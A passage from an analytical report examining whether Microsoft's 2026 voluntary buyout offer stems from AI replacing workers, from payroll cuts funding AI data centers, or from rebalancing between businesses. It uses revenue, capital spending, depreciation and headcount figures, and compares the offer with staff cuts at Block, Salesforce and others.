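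The first of those two figures appears to be too low. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal year 2025 was $281.7 billion, up 15%, according to Telecomlive's *What Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told employees in his annual letter*. With 228,000 employees, that comes to $1.24 million each. The year before, revenue was about $245 billion with roughly the same number of people:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Employees at year end | Revenue per employee |
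|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $245 billion | 228,000 | $1.07 million |
| 2025 | $281.7 billion | 228,000 | $1.24 million |
| 2026 | $331.8 billion | 223,000 | $1.49 million |

The $1.1 million figure matches fiscal 2024, so the comparison may cover two years of growth instead of one. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was still large, at about 20%.

Microsoft's smaller workforce accounts for only about $33,000 of the $252,000 increase in revenue per employee, and the rest came from higher sales. If the company had kept all 228,000 employees in 2026, revenue per employee would still have reached $1.46 million.

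About half of the additional sales came from Azure, which rents out computing power from Microsoft's data centers. Azure's revenue rose from more than $75 billion in fiscal 2025 to more than $100 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Microsoft's total revenue rose by $50 billion in the same period.

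Selling more cloud computing raises revenue per employee even if AI replaces nobody. Suppose Microsoft opens data centers that bring in $5 billion a year and need 1,000 people to run them. That is $5 million per employee, more than three times the company average, so the average rises. The added revenue comes from customers paying to use the chips in those data centers. Revenue per employee also doesn't subtract the cost of the chips and electricity.

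The timing also weakens the argument. Azhar found that Microsoft's revenue and headcount stopped growing together after 2022. At that time, Copilot suggested a few lines of code at a time, and agents that could build most of a product were still about three years away. Savings from AI may help explain why headcount has stayed flat since 2025, but they explain little of why it first fell behind revenue.

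## The case that payroll is being cut to pay for AI infrastructure

Microsoft may also be holding down its headcount because data centers take up money it would once have spent on staff. The October offer would save far too little to pay for the data centers, but it could slightly offset their effect on Microsoft's operating margin.

### Who makes the argument

The sources cited as evidence that Microsoft is cutting payroll to pay for AI infrastructure differ in how strongly they link the two. The Associated Press story, which ABC News published as *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), makes the weakest claim. It reports that Microsoft made the offer "as the software giant spends heavily on artificial intelligence", but doesn't claim that the spending explains the offer. The Tom's Hardware headline goes further and suggests that AI costs led to the offer.

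The investment bank KeyBanc gave a more precise explanation on the day of the announcement, attributing the offer to Microsoft's efforts to preserve its margins as infrastructure costs rise, Millward reported. That explanation could be right even if Microsoft can easily afford its data centers, because a company with plenty of cash can still want to protect its margins.

John reported that some economists see the offer as part of a broader shift at big technology companies toward fewer workers and more equipment. But the summary at the top of his article says outside economists "largely agree" with Microsoft that the offer is not about cutting headcount.

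Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, clearly supports the part about more equipment. The company's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from about $900,000 per employee in June 2025 to $1.4 million a year later. Almost all of the increase came from buying more equipment, since the figure would still have reached $1.37 million if Microsoft's workforce had not shrunk by 5,000 that year.

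Microsoft's own statements to investors are better evidence than any of this coverage that payroll is being cut to pay for AI infrastructure. In its annual report, the company warned that its investments in AI infrastructure "may decrease our operating margins". In April 2026, Hood told investors to expect headcount to fall again in the next fiscal year, according to CFO Dive. By July, she had also told them that capital expenditure would grow in that same fiscal year.

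The headcount forecast seems to conflict with Microsoft's assurance in October that it did not intend to shrink its workforce significantly. Both can be true, because the July 2026 layoffs fell in the new fiscal year and alone removed about 2% of staff. Still, six months before the October offer, Microsoft was planning for fewer employees and more data centers in the same year.

### What Microsoft is spending

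Several figures for Microsoft's spending are in circulation. They cover different periods and don't all measure the same thing:

| Period | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | $64.6 billion | Cash paid for property and equipment |
| Fiscal year 2026 | $115.9 billion | Cash paid for property and equipment |
| July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | Capital expenditure, including finance leases |
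| Calendar year 2026, forecast in July | About $175 billion | Capital expenditure, including finance leases |
| Calendar year 2026, forecast in October | About $170 billion | Capital expenditure, including finance leases |

A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat as if the company had bought the asset on credit. Microsoft counts the whole lease as capital expenditure at the start but pays for it over many years. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capital expenditure of $41 billion for the June quarter, including $5.6 billion in finance leases. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment that quarter.

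The July forecast of $175 billion partly reflected an accounting change. Microsoft had decided to depreciate its data centers over 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so accountants no longer treat the lease as a purchase, and many future leases dropped out of capital expenditure. Hood said her expectations were otherwise unchanged, which means Microsoft planned to build as much as before.

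The later $5 billion cut in the year's spending forecast, to $170 billion, doesn't look like a decision to save money either. Hood told analysts in October that late deliveries of capacity from other companies had held down spending in the September quarter (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Those delays probably explain much of the cut.

### What the departures would save

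Microsoft does not publish the average cost of an employee, so any estimate of the savings has to start with a guess. A reasonable guess is $250,000 a year for salary, stock and benefits. That may be too high for a group that includes staff in India, and too low for senior engineers near Seattle.

As a rough check, Microsoft's annual report lists operating expenses of $70.2 billion for fiscal 2026, which is $315,000 per employee. That total includes advertising, legal fees and computing power for research, so staff costs within it are lower. But it leaves out the pay of some employees, such as consultants, which Microsoft counts elsewhere as a cost of delivering services.

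At $250,000 each, the company's 5% ceiling for uptake and the 30% uptake of the spring program give these results:

| | 3,000 leavers | 18,000 leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per year | $0.75 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Share of $170 billion in capital expenditure | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Days of capital expenditure it would cover | Under 2 | About 10 |

A different guess would not change the result much. At $400,000 each, 18,000 departures would save $7.2 billion a year, or about 4% of the $170 billion.

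The savings also come too late to pay for any of that spending. Employees who accept the offer leave on 31 December 2026, so Microsoft pays their salaries for all of 2026. The savings start in 2027, when Microsoft's capital expenditure will probably be higher.

The calculation also assumes that Microsoft doesn't fill any of the vacated jobs. If it filled half of them at the same pay, the savings would halve. If it filled all of them at that pay, it would save nothing and still have to pay the severance.

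### What it costs to let people go

The spring retirement program is the best guide to the cost of the October offer. Microsoft planned a $900 million charge for the spring program, which GeekWire noted was roughly one day of the company's revenue. About 3,000 people accepted, so the charge comes to about $300,000 per person, more than the assumed cost of employing someone for a year.

The program cost less than that, though on the July call Microsoft didn't say how much less. The $300,000 is therefore a high estimate even for the spring.

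The October package should cost less per person, because it is less generous and many of those eligible have fewer years of service. An engineer with five years at the company and base pay of $150,000 would get about $58,000, based on the twenty weeks' pay that Avier Advisors lists for that length of service. Some of her shares would also continue to vest. A total of $100,000 seems plausible, but that is a guess.

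The first 12 months after the departures would then look like this:

| | 3,000 leavers | 18,000 leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in staff costs | $0.75 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Exit costs at $300,000 each | $0.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Net result | −$0.15 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| Exit costs at $100,000 each | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Net result | +$0.45 billion | +$2.7 billion |

If each buyout cost $300,000, Microsoft would lose money on the offer in the first year however many people accepted, because it would spend $300,000 per worker to save $250,000. It would break even after a little over 14 months, or after about five months if each buyout cost $100,000. From then on it would save $250,000 a year per job for as long as the job stayed empty.

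A buyout is therefore a reasonable way to lower costs for several years but a poor way to raise cash quickly.

### Comparing the savings with depreciation

Someone who thinks Microsoft is cutting payroll to pay for AI infrastructure could fairly object to comparing the savings with capital expenditure. If investors care mainly about margins, the savings should be compared with the depreciation that new equipment adds.

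About three-quarters of the $45.2 billion Microsoft spent in the September quarter, or about $33.9 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, as 陆 reported in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). In its annual report, Microsoft gives servers and network equipment a useful life of two to six years. Over six years, $33.9 billion of equipment adds about $5.7 billion a year in depreciation.

Savings of $0.75 billion from 3,000 leavers would offset 13% of the depreciation from one quarter's equipment, and savings of $4.5 billion from 18,000 leavers would offset about 80%. So if uptake were as high as in the spring, the savings would cover most of that depreciation.

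However, the comparison makes the savings look relatively large because it assumes the equipment lasts six years, the longest life in Microsoft's range. If the equipment lasted four years, it would add $8.5 billion a year.

More importantly, the October offer happens once, but Microsoft buys equipment every quarter. Four quarters of buying short-lived equipment at the September quarter's pace would add almost $23 billion a year in depreciation. The savings from 3,000 departures would offset about 3% of that, or 12 days of purchases, and the savings from 18,000 would offset 20%.

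Total depreciation won't rise by the full $23 billion, because older servers drop out of the calculation at the end of their useful lives. But Microsoft was buying far less equipment a few years ago, so not much drops out. Its depreciation was $15.2 billion in fiscal 2024, $22.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. The $12.3 billion increase in fiscal 2026 was about 16 times what 3,000 departures would save in a year.

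Depreciation is also likely to grow faster than capital expenditure for a while. Short-lived assets rose from half of Microsoft's capital expenditure a year earlier to about 66% in the three quarters that followed, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. A dollar spent on a server with a six-year life reduces profit by about 17 cents a year, compared with 4 cents for a dollar spent on a building with a 25-year life. The shift from buildings to chips therefore brings more of the cost into the next few years.

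### What has happened to the margin

So far, Microsoft's operating margin has risen despite the extra depreciation. These percentages come from the figures in its annual report:

| Share of revenue | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| Operating expenses | 23.2% | 21.2% |
| Operating margin | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Microsoft's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as running data centers for customers, fell by almost one percentage point. Microsoft attributed this to investment in AI infrastructure and growing use of its AI products. But operating expenses fell by two percentage points as a share of revenue, which more than offset the drop in gross margin.

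KeyBanc's explanation fits these figures quite well. Microsoft's operating expenses rose by $4.9 billion, or 7%, while revenue rose by 18%. Holding down headcount presumably helped slow the growth in expenses, but Microsoft did not have to reduce them.

Customers are paying for much of the new equipment. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, Herrera reported. That averages almost $7 billion a year, which is more than the yearly depreciation on the short-lived equipment Microsoft bought in the September quarter. Microsoft also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff out of that money, but it doesn't have to pay for its chips through payroll cuts alone.

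Microsoft's operating margin rose again in the September quarter, to almost 50%. Operating income grew 21% to $45.9 billion and revenue grew 19% to $92.3 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Its shares also reached a record high in October, before the offer, so investors were not obviously demanding cuts. They may, however, have paid that price because they expected the margin to hold.

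In October, Hood forecast that the operating margin for the December quarter would be slightly below the previous year's. In July, she had forecast that the margin would fall by less than a percentage point for fiscal 2027 as a whole.

Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter was equivalent to about $369 billion a year, so one percentage point of margin is worth $3.7 billion. A full year of savings from 3,000 employees leaving would add 0.2 points, and savings from 18,000 would add 1.2 points. High uptake could therefore cancel out the whole decline that Hood expects, while the uptake Microsoft forecasts would make a small difference.

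Even this estimate is too generous, because fiscal 2027 ends on 30 June, six months after people leave, and Microsoft has to deduct the exit costs in the same year. If 3,000 people leave and each exit costs $100,000, Microsoft would save $375 million in salaries that year and spend $300 million on exits. The remaining $75 million would raise the margin by 0.02 percentage points. If 18,000 people leave, the margin would rise by about 0.1 points. If each exit costs $300,000, the offer would reduce the margin in both cases.

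So the October offer does little to protect the margin in the current fiscal year. It could help in fiscal 2028, when Microsoft would get a full year of savings without the exit costs, and when its depreciation will probably be much higher. KeyBanc's explanation makes the most sense if executives were already planning for that year.

### Is Microsoft short of cash?

Microsoft may want to protect its margin, but it does not seem to need cash. It made a profit of $36.6 billion in the September quarter and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. At that rate, it pays shareholders about as much in a week as it would save in a year from 3,000 departures. If it badly needed money, it could buy back fewer shares without having to pay severance.

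Microsoft's operations generated $182.9 billion in cash in fiscal 2026. The company spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $67 billion, compared with about $72 billion the year before. That spending rose by more than $51 billion, but free cash flow fell by only about $5 billion because customers paid more and the company paid less in tax.

Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to remain positive throughout fiscal 2027. 财联社 contrasted Microsoft with other operators of very large data centers on this point, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders. The claim that a company needs to cut payroll to pay for data centers is more plausible for Meta, whose free cash flow had just turned negative.

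Equipment supply limited Microsoft's spending more than money did in the September quarter. In July Hood forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion for the quarter, and analysts expected $50.7 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion because some of the capacity it wanted arrived late. The shortfall of about $5 billion in three months was more than 18,000 departures would save in a year. Hood said customers still wanted more computing power than the company could supply.

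Microsoft could also free up far more money by slowing its purchases than by cutting jobs. When an analyst asked Hood in July how the company would cope if the industry built too many data centers, she said it could slow its spending on processors, the largest part of its capital expenditure. Pausing all capital expenditure for two days would free up more cash than cutting 3,000 salaries would save in a year.

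But Microsoft's cash position is less comfortable than its free cash flow suggests. At the end of June 2026, it owed $26.7 billion for property and equipment it had already bought, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. If that amount had not grown, free cash flow would have been about $20 billion lower.

Microsoft also spent $22.2 billion more on other investments than the year before, mainly to help with the purchase of components. Free cash flow doesn't include this spending. Much of the money seems to be owed back to Microsoft, since the amounts other companies owe it related to server components rose from $8.2 billion to $27.8 billion. But Microsoft can't spend that money until those companies pay. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion over the year.

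Microsoft also has purchase commitments of $169 billion for fiscal 2027, mostly for data centers, and construction commitments of almost $30 billion. Together they exceed its operating cash flow for fiscal 2026. Operating cash flow is growing quickly, so Hood's forecast of positive free cash flow may well be right. But Microsoft had $67 billion of free cash flow the year before, so a forecast that it will merely stay above zero suggests that she expects a much smaller surplus.

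Even so, saving $0.75 billion on salaries would barely affect commitments of this size. Microsoft has a AAA credit rating, the highest there is, so it can borrow cheaply. It said in its annual report that it expects to have enough money for its operations and capital expenditure for the foreseeable future. Microsoft is very unlikely to have made the October offer because it needed the cash.

### When computing and salaries share a budget

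The most convincing version of the argument that payroll is paying for AI infrastructure concerns Microsoft's operating expenses. Microsoft counts the computing power it uses to train its own AI models as a research and development expense, along with product developers' salaries and depreciation on the equipment they use. Spending more on computing can therefore leave less of the same budget for staff, even at a company with plenty of cash.

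A hypothetical research division spends $80 million a year on staff and $20 million on computing. Executives let its budget grow by 7%, to $107 million, but its computing costs double to $40 million. That leaves $67 million for staff, a cut of 16%. The division would have to lose people even if the company were making record profits, whether or not AI could do any of their work.

Microsoft shows some signs of something like this. In the June 2026 quarter, its operating expenses rose 10% while its headcount fell 2%. Microsoft attributed the increase mainly to research computing capacity, talent and data. Hood forecast that operating expenses would grow by a mid to high single-digit percentage in fiscal 2027 for the same reasons, and she had told investors to expect fewer employees that year.

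The word "talent" complicates the argument because it means some of the extra money goes to people. If Microsoft has fewer finance staff and pays more for AI researchers, it is moving money between groups of employees, which fits the rebalancing reading. Operating expenses in the June quarter also included severance and an Xbox write-down, so the 10% increase overstates the growth in spending on computing and pay.

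Microsoft's slower hiring probably saves more than the October offer. If Microsoft had kept hiring at its earlier pace, it would have at least 30,000 more employees. At $250,000 each, they would cost at least $7.5 billion a year, which is ten times the savings from 3,000 departures and about 60% of the increase in depreciation in fiscal 2026. If payroll is helping to pay for AI infrastructure, most of the money comes from jobs that Microsoft never created. But the size of the savings alone doesn't show why Microsoft didn't create them.

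Microsoft doesn't publish how much of its operating expenses goes to employees and how much to computing. A new US accounting standard will require the company to report employee compensation and depreciation separately within each type of expense, starting with its annual report for fiscal 2028.

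## Which teams received the offer, and what that suggests

Until Microsoft reports those figures, its choice of teams is useful evidence about why it made the October offer. Microsoft mostly left out the people who sell its cloud services, run its data centers and handle security, which fits the funding and rebalancing readings better than the displacement reading. But the offer also went to teams that build AI products, and none of the three readings easily explains that.

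### Who was in and who was out

Microsoft has not published a full list of eligible teams. Devadasan reported on 4 December that employees had learned they were eligible through individual emails.

The most detailed list comes from a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that the offer covers AI experiences, Copilot, finance, human resources, Xbox, and Windows and Devices. The person said it leaves out marketing, security and the commercial business, which sells to companies and other organizations. Bloomberg reported a similar list, though both news agencies may have relied on the same source.

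A Microsoft spokesperson partly confirmed this, saying some data center, sales and marketing employees are not eligible. The word "some" suggests a few marketing staff may have received the offer after all.

Most of the 60,000 eligible people probably work in product teams. The offer excludes the commercial business, and Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists only 14,000 employees worldwide in general and administration, the category where companies normally put finance and human resources. Even if all 14,000 were eligible, at least 46,000 of the eligible people would work elsewhere.

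Coleman's October memo attributed the differences between teams to each business's staffing needs, customer commitments and priorities. That explanation is compatible with all three readings, so the list of teams is better evidence.

### What each reading predicts

If Microsoft made the offer mainly because AI can replace workers, the offer should have gone to teams where AI can do the largest share of the work. Those would include software engineering, routine finance and personnel work, and much of marketing, where AI can draft advertisements and product descriptions. Technicians who replace broken servers in data centers should not have received it.

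If Microsoft mainly wants to free up money for infrastructure, we would expect it to have made the offer wherever it could save on salaries without hurting cloud sales. It would keep the people who win cloud customers, run the data centers and protect customers' systems, and accept departures almost anywhere else.

Rebalancing would involve two steps. Microsoft would make the offer in businesses that are shrinking, and it would hire in businesses that are growing.

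Microsoft's results for the September quarter, published two days after the offer, show which businesses those are. Azure's revenue rose 48% from a year earlier. Commercial customers had also signed contracts for $677 billion in revenue that Microsoft had yet to record, up 73% from a year earlier. Revenue from Windows and devices, which includes the license fees that PC makers pay, fell 22%, and revenue from Xbox content and services fell 2%.

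Xbox has been declining for a while. Its content and services revenue fell 5% in the December 2025 quarter (Microsoft, 2026) and 5% again in the March quarter (Microsoft, 2026). Windows and devices revenue fell much more suddenly. It rose 1% in the December quarter and fell 2% in the March quarter. This revenue depends heavily on how many PCs manufacturers ship, so some of the 22% drop could reverse if the PC market recovers.

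### How well the predictions fit

The table compares the reported list with these predictions. The entries are rough judgments, especially for displacement, because Microsoft has not published how much of each team's work AI can do.

| Team | What happened | If displacement | If funding | If rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and Devices | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Xbox | Offer | Unclear | Offer | Offer |
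| Finance and human resources | Offer | Offer | Offer | Unclear |
| Copilot and AI experiences | Offer | Offer | No offer | No offer |
| Commercial business | No offer | Unclear | No offer | No offer |
| Security | No offer | Offer | No offer | No offer |
| Marketing | No offer | Offer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Some data center staff | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer |

The funding explanation matches six of the eight rows and conflicts with one. Rebalancing matches five and conflicts with one, and displacement matches four and conflicts with two.

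These scores are weak evidence. The funding reading scores well partly because its prediction is loose. Most of Microsoft's staff could leave without the company directly losing a cloud sale. The funding and rebalancing readings are also hard to separate, because their predictions never conflict in the table. They differ only for finance and human resources, which have no revenue of their own to grow or shrink.

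The head of each organization chose whether to take part, so the pattern also reflects the decisions of only perhaps a dozen executives. Hood, who runs finance, and Coleman, who runs human resources, were the two executives who explained the offer to staff, and they may have felt unable to exclude their own teams. If so, the inclusion of those teams is weak evidence about automation or cost.

### Security and marketing

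Of the two cases, security is the harder one to explain as AI replacing workers. Engineers in security and Windows both write, test and repair code, so AI coding tools should help both groups. If Microsoft had chosen teams by how much of their work AI could do, it would probably have treated the two groups alike.

The displacement argument can explain the difference if it also accounts for each team's workload. Even if AI raises the productivity of Windows and security engineers equally, Microsoft needs fewer engineers only where the amount of work grows more slowly than productivity. It would then offer buyouts to Windows engineers if their workload was constant, and keep its security engineers if theirs was growing fast.

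This version is plausible but hard to tell apart from rebalancing, because in both cases Microsoft lets people go where demand is weak. It also assumes that Windows engineers have less to do when Windows revenue falls, which may not be true. An operating system needs roughly the same security updates whether PC makers ship 50 million copies or 40 million, and AI tools have recently been finding more flaws for the Windows team to fix. If Microsoft shrinks that team anyway, the more likely reason is that Windows brings in less money to pay its engineers.

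Marketing's exclusion from the offer is hard to explain if AI is replacing workers, because AI can already do part of marketing's work. Microsoft may need marketing to sell cloud and AI services and not want to lose experienced people while demand is strong. That would fit the view that payroll cuts are funding AI infrastructure. But marketing staff also promote Xbox and Windows, and there is no obvious reason to protect those jobs. The chief marketing officer may have preferred to choose who leaves rather than let employees volunteer.

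Being left out of the offer doesn't mean a job is safe. Coleman wrote that July's layoffs fell mostly in the commercial and Xbox organizations, so the commercial business may have stayed out in October because it had already made its cuts. But Xbox also lost people in July and still took part, so earlier cuts didn't keep every organization out of the offer.

### Why include the Copilot teams?

Copilot is the hardest case for both the funding and rebalancing explanations. Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*, quotes Nadella as saying that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for office software, had passed 30 million paid seats. Microsoft would not normally use buyouts to shrink a business like that.

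Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for a consumer assistant, which its annual report groups with Bing in the search advertising business. It isn't clear which Copilot teams received the offer. But search advertising revenue grew 12% in the September quarter, so the puzzle remains even if the offer went to the consumer teams.

There are at least three possible explanations. Copilot teams may need fewer engineers because they use AI agents heavily, as the 11 developers of Copilot Cowork did. They may have to save on salaries because their computing costs are rising. Or Microsoft may want roughly as many people on Copilot as before, but with different skills.

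A hiring freeze in March 2026 gives some support to the last of these, because The Next Web reported that Microsoft exempted its AI teams. If the same teams could hire in the spring and let people leave with severance in the autumn, Microsoft was probably trying to change who worked on them. This would also fit Nadella's advice that people who felt stuck in a team could "vote with their feet". However, Copilot may not have counted as an AI team under the freeze, and the exemption may have ended before October.

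John draws a similar lesson from the Copilot teams. He thinks the list roughly shows where Microsoft wants to keep people, but doesn't simply separate the teams that gain from AI from those that lose.

### Where headcount has fallen

The list of teams shows only where Microsoft was willing to lose people. To test the rebalancing reading properly, one also has to know where it was hiring. Microsoft doesn't publish headcount for each business, but it does publish it by type of work. The June 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) and the June 2026 figures from its successor:

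| Type of work | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 89,000 | 89,000 | 0 |
| Product research and development | 80,000 | 77,000 | −3,000 (−4%) |
| Sales and marketing | 44,000 | 43,000 | −1,000 (−2%) |
| General and administration | 15,000 | 14,000 | −1,000 (−7%) |
| Total | 228,000 | 223,000 | −5,000 (−2%) |

Product development lost the most people, and administration appears to have lost the largest share. Microsoft rounds these numbers to the nearest thousand, so the true drop in administration could be anywhere from a few people to almost 2,000. The drop in product development is more certain, at 2,000 or more.

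Both declines fit the explanation that AI is replacing workers, since AI is good at coding and routine office work. They also fit the explanation that payroll cuts are funding AI infrastructure. Microsoft's research budget covers both its product developers and the computing power for training AI models, and administrative staff don't bring in sales.

The figures give the rebalancing reading less support, because no category grew. But the table wouldn't show an engineer moving from Xbox to Azure, because both jobs count as product development. Operations includes data center staff, consultants and product support, so hiring in data centers could have hidden a fall in support jobs.

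About 4,000 of the 5,000 net losses were in the United States, where headcount fell from 125,000 to 121,000. Elsewhere it fell from 103,000 to 102,000. The larger US drop could reflect an effort to save money, since technology salaries are high there. But the spring retirement program, which was open only to US staff, could account for much of the difference if most of those who accepted had left by the end of June.

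The March hiring freeze is harder to reconcile with the rebalancing reading than the headcount table is. According to Gadget Hacks, a small technology site, the freeze covered Azure and North American sales. Azure was growing faster than almost anything else at Microsoft, so if the company were moving staff toward its growing businesses, it should have been hiring there.

The hiring freeze is easier to explain if Microsoft is using payroll savings to fund AI infrastructure. Azure needs more servers to serve more customers, but it may not need many more people, and Microsoft could use the money it saved on hiring to help pay for the servers. Excluding the commercial business from the October offer would also fit if Microsoft is trying to keep its existing salespeople without adding many new ones. But the freeze came seven months before the offer, and Microsoft may have lifted it by then.

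### Why volunteers are a poor way to automate jobs

A company that wants to replace particular jobs with AI has a good reason not to ask for volunteers, because the volunteers may not hold those jobs.

Suppose a finance department has 100 employees, and 20 of them process payments that software can now handle. The company makes everyone an offer, and four people accept. If all 100 were equally likely to accept, there is about a 40% chance that none of the four would be a payment processor. The company might lose two tax specialists, an auditor and a budget analyst, and still employ all 20 payment processors. Layoffs would let it cut those 20 jobs directly, and Microsoft showed in July that it was willing to lay people off.

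Employees are not equally likely to accept, either. Suppose two engineers in the same job are each offered 20 weeks' pay to leave. One expects to find a similar job in six weeks and would come out 14 weeks' pay ahead, while the other expects to need 40 weeks and would lose 20 weeks' pay. AI may be equally good at both engineers' work, but only the one other employers want has a financial reason to leave. She can also use the weeks before the deadline to look for a job, as Camacho Moran, the employment lawyer, pointed out to Munis in April.

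The technology commentator Dare Obasanjo made this criticism of the October offer in a post quoted by Tsai, arguing that a company's best people are the most likely to take a buyout because they have options even in a difficult job market. He added that the offer was bad for morale because Microsoft was telling 60,000 people that it could accept losing them.

Obasanjo is probably right that some strong employees will leave, but a buyout also attracts people who are doing badly or have too little to do. When Google made a similar offer to some US teams in 2025, Nick Fox, a senior vice president, asked staff who were performing well and enjoying their work not to take it. He described the offer as a way out for people who disagreed with the strategy, lacked energy for the work or were struggling to meet expectations.

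An anonymous former Microsoft employee, also quoted by Tsai, seems to come close to fitting Fox's description. They resigned in June 2026, at level 63, after eight years at the company. They blamed constant reorganizations and said they had done very little work in their last six months. They had interviewed with other teams, including two in the cloud business, but none took them. Microsoft would probably have lost little if someone like this had accepted the October offer, but AI had nothing to do with their idleness. Their account also suggests that moving staff between businesses can fail even when the employee is willing.

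Managers could make departures less random by quietly encouraging certain people to take the offer. Obasanjo wrote that one manager had advised a top-rated employee, who had earned twice the target bonus and stock, to take the "voluntary retirement program". This is a secondhand story about one person, and it may have nothing to do with October, because "voluntary retirement program" is the name of the spring program. The story also isn't about automation, since the manager may have wanted to save money on a high salary or may just have been giving friendly advice.

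### Which jobs Microsoft fills again

The main counterargument is that employees choose whether to leave, but Microsoft chooses which jobs to refill. It can therefore use a voluntary offer to automate work, though more slowly than through layoffs.

In the finance department with 100 employees, the company could train a payment processor to take over from the budget analyst who left. Software would then do that processor's old work, and the department would have one fewer job, even though no payment processor had volunteered to leave. This works only when people can learn the vacant job fairly quickly. A payment processor might learn to prepare budgets within a few months, but is unlikely to become a tax specialist in that time.

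Microsoft's handling of the vacancies will therefore be better evidence of its motives than the list of eligible teams. If it replaces a departing budget analyst, it evidently still needs the work and is willing to pay for it, so the departure supports neither the claim that AI is replacing workers nor the claim that payroll cuts are funding infrastructure. If it leaves the job empty and opens a new one in Azure, that would be good evidence of rebalancing.

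A job that stays empty, with no new job created elsewhere, is harder to interpret. If the department produces the same budgets with the help of AI, the departure is consistent with AI replacing the worker. If it stops producing some of them, or the remaining staff work longer hours, Microsoft is more likely to be saving money. Some jobs may also stay empty for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a company that is hiring fewer people needs fewer recruiters.

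When Microsoft announced the spring program, it did not say whether it would fill the jobs that people left. Its next annual report may not show whether it refilled the October ones either. If 3,000 people leave and Microsoft replaces half of them, the net loss would be 1,500 jobs spread over several types of work, and rounding to the nearest thousand could hide much of it. The report's figures will also reflect the 4,800 job cuts Microsoft made in July. Job advertisements from the participating teams in early 2027 would be a better guide, particularly if they show whether Microsoft is looking for the skills it just lost.

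## What other companies said when they cut staff

Microsoft won't advertise for replacements until 2027, but other employers have already cut staff and given plainer reasons. In most cases, the company also had a plausible motive it didn't state.

| Company and date | Jobs cut | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, 2022 to 2024 | About 2,100, mostly by not replacing leavers | AI could do the work |
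| Salesforce, 2025 | About 4,000 in customer support | AI agents answer customers' questions |
| Amazon, October 2025 | About 14,000 office jobs | Company culture |
| Block, February 2026 | More than 4,000 | AI lets a smaller team do more |
| Meta, spring 2026 | About 8,000 | Offsetting the cost of other investments |

### Block: a smaller team with AI tools

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, which owns the payment services Cash App and Square, told staff that headcount would fall from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, according to Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026). In a letter to shareholders quoted by the trade publication Payments Dive, he wrote that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools "can do more and do it better". Microsoft has said nothing this direct about its own cuts. It expects to lose about 1.3% of its staff through the October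 offer, while Block cut about 40%.

Block's gross profit rose 22% to $3.2 billion in the September quarter, while its spending on product development fell 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese business report. The report concluded that AI and automation were filling the gap left by the departing staff. Dorsey had said in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before, according to Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026).

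Block's profit figures show that it could do without 4,000 employees for several months, but not that AI was doing their work. Cash App produced about three-quarters of the increase in gross profit. Its monthly users rose only 4% while its gross profit rose 27%, so Block earned about 22% more per user. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also credited steady consumer spending. A payments company can keep earning money from existing software, at least for a while, after losing many of the people who built it.

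Block had other reasons to shrink. Mason reported in *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. Block had also grown quickly. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and even after the cut it was about 50% larger than before the pandemic.

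By December Dorsey was emphasizing a different problem, a chain of command that slowed down information, and said the company needed fewer managers, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). He may believe AI can now pass on the information that managers used to, which would make the two explanations compatible. But companies were removing layers of management long before they had AI tools.

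Block's restructuring cost about $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each person who left. That is close to $100,000, the lower of the two exit costs assumed earlier for Microsoft, and far below the $300,000 per person that Microsoft budgeted in the spring.

### Salesforce and Klarna: customer support

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has a stronger claim to have replaced staff with AI. It cut about 4,000 customer service roles after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he needed "less heads", according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). Benioff said the support staff fell from 9,000 to about 5,000. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) reports 5,000 layoffs at Salesforce, many of them in customer service, so the higher figure may include cuts in other departments.

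Not all of the 4,000 lost their jobs. Salesforce said its AI agents had reduced the number of cases its support engineers handled, and that it no longer needed to refill those jobs. It also said it had moved hundreds of people into sales and other work. Salesforce's experience makes it more believable that AI saved Microsoft $500 million in its call centers.

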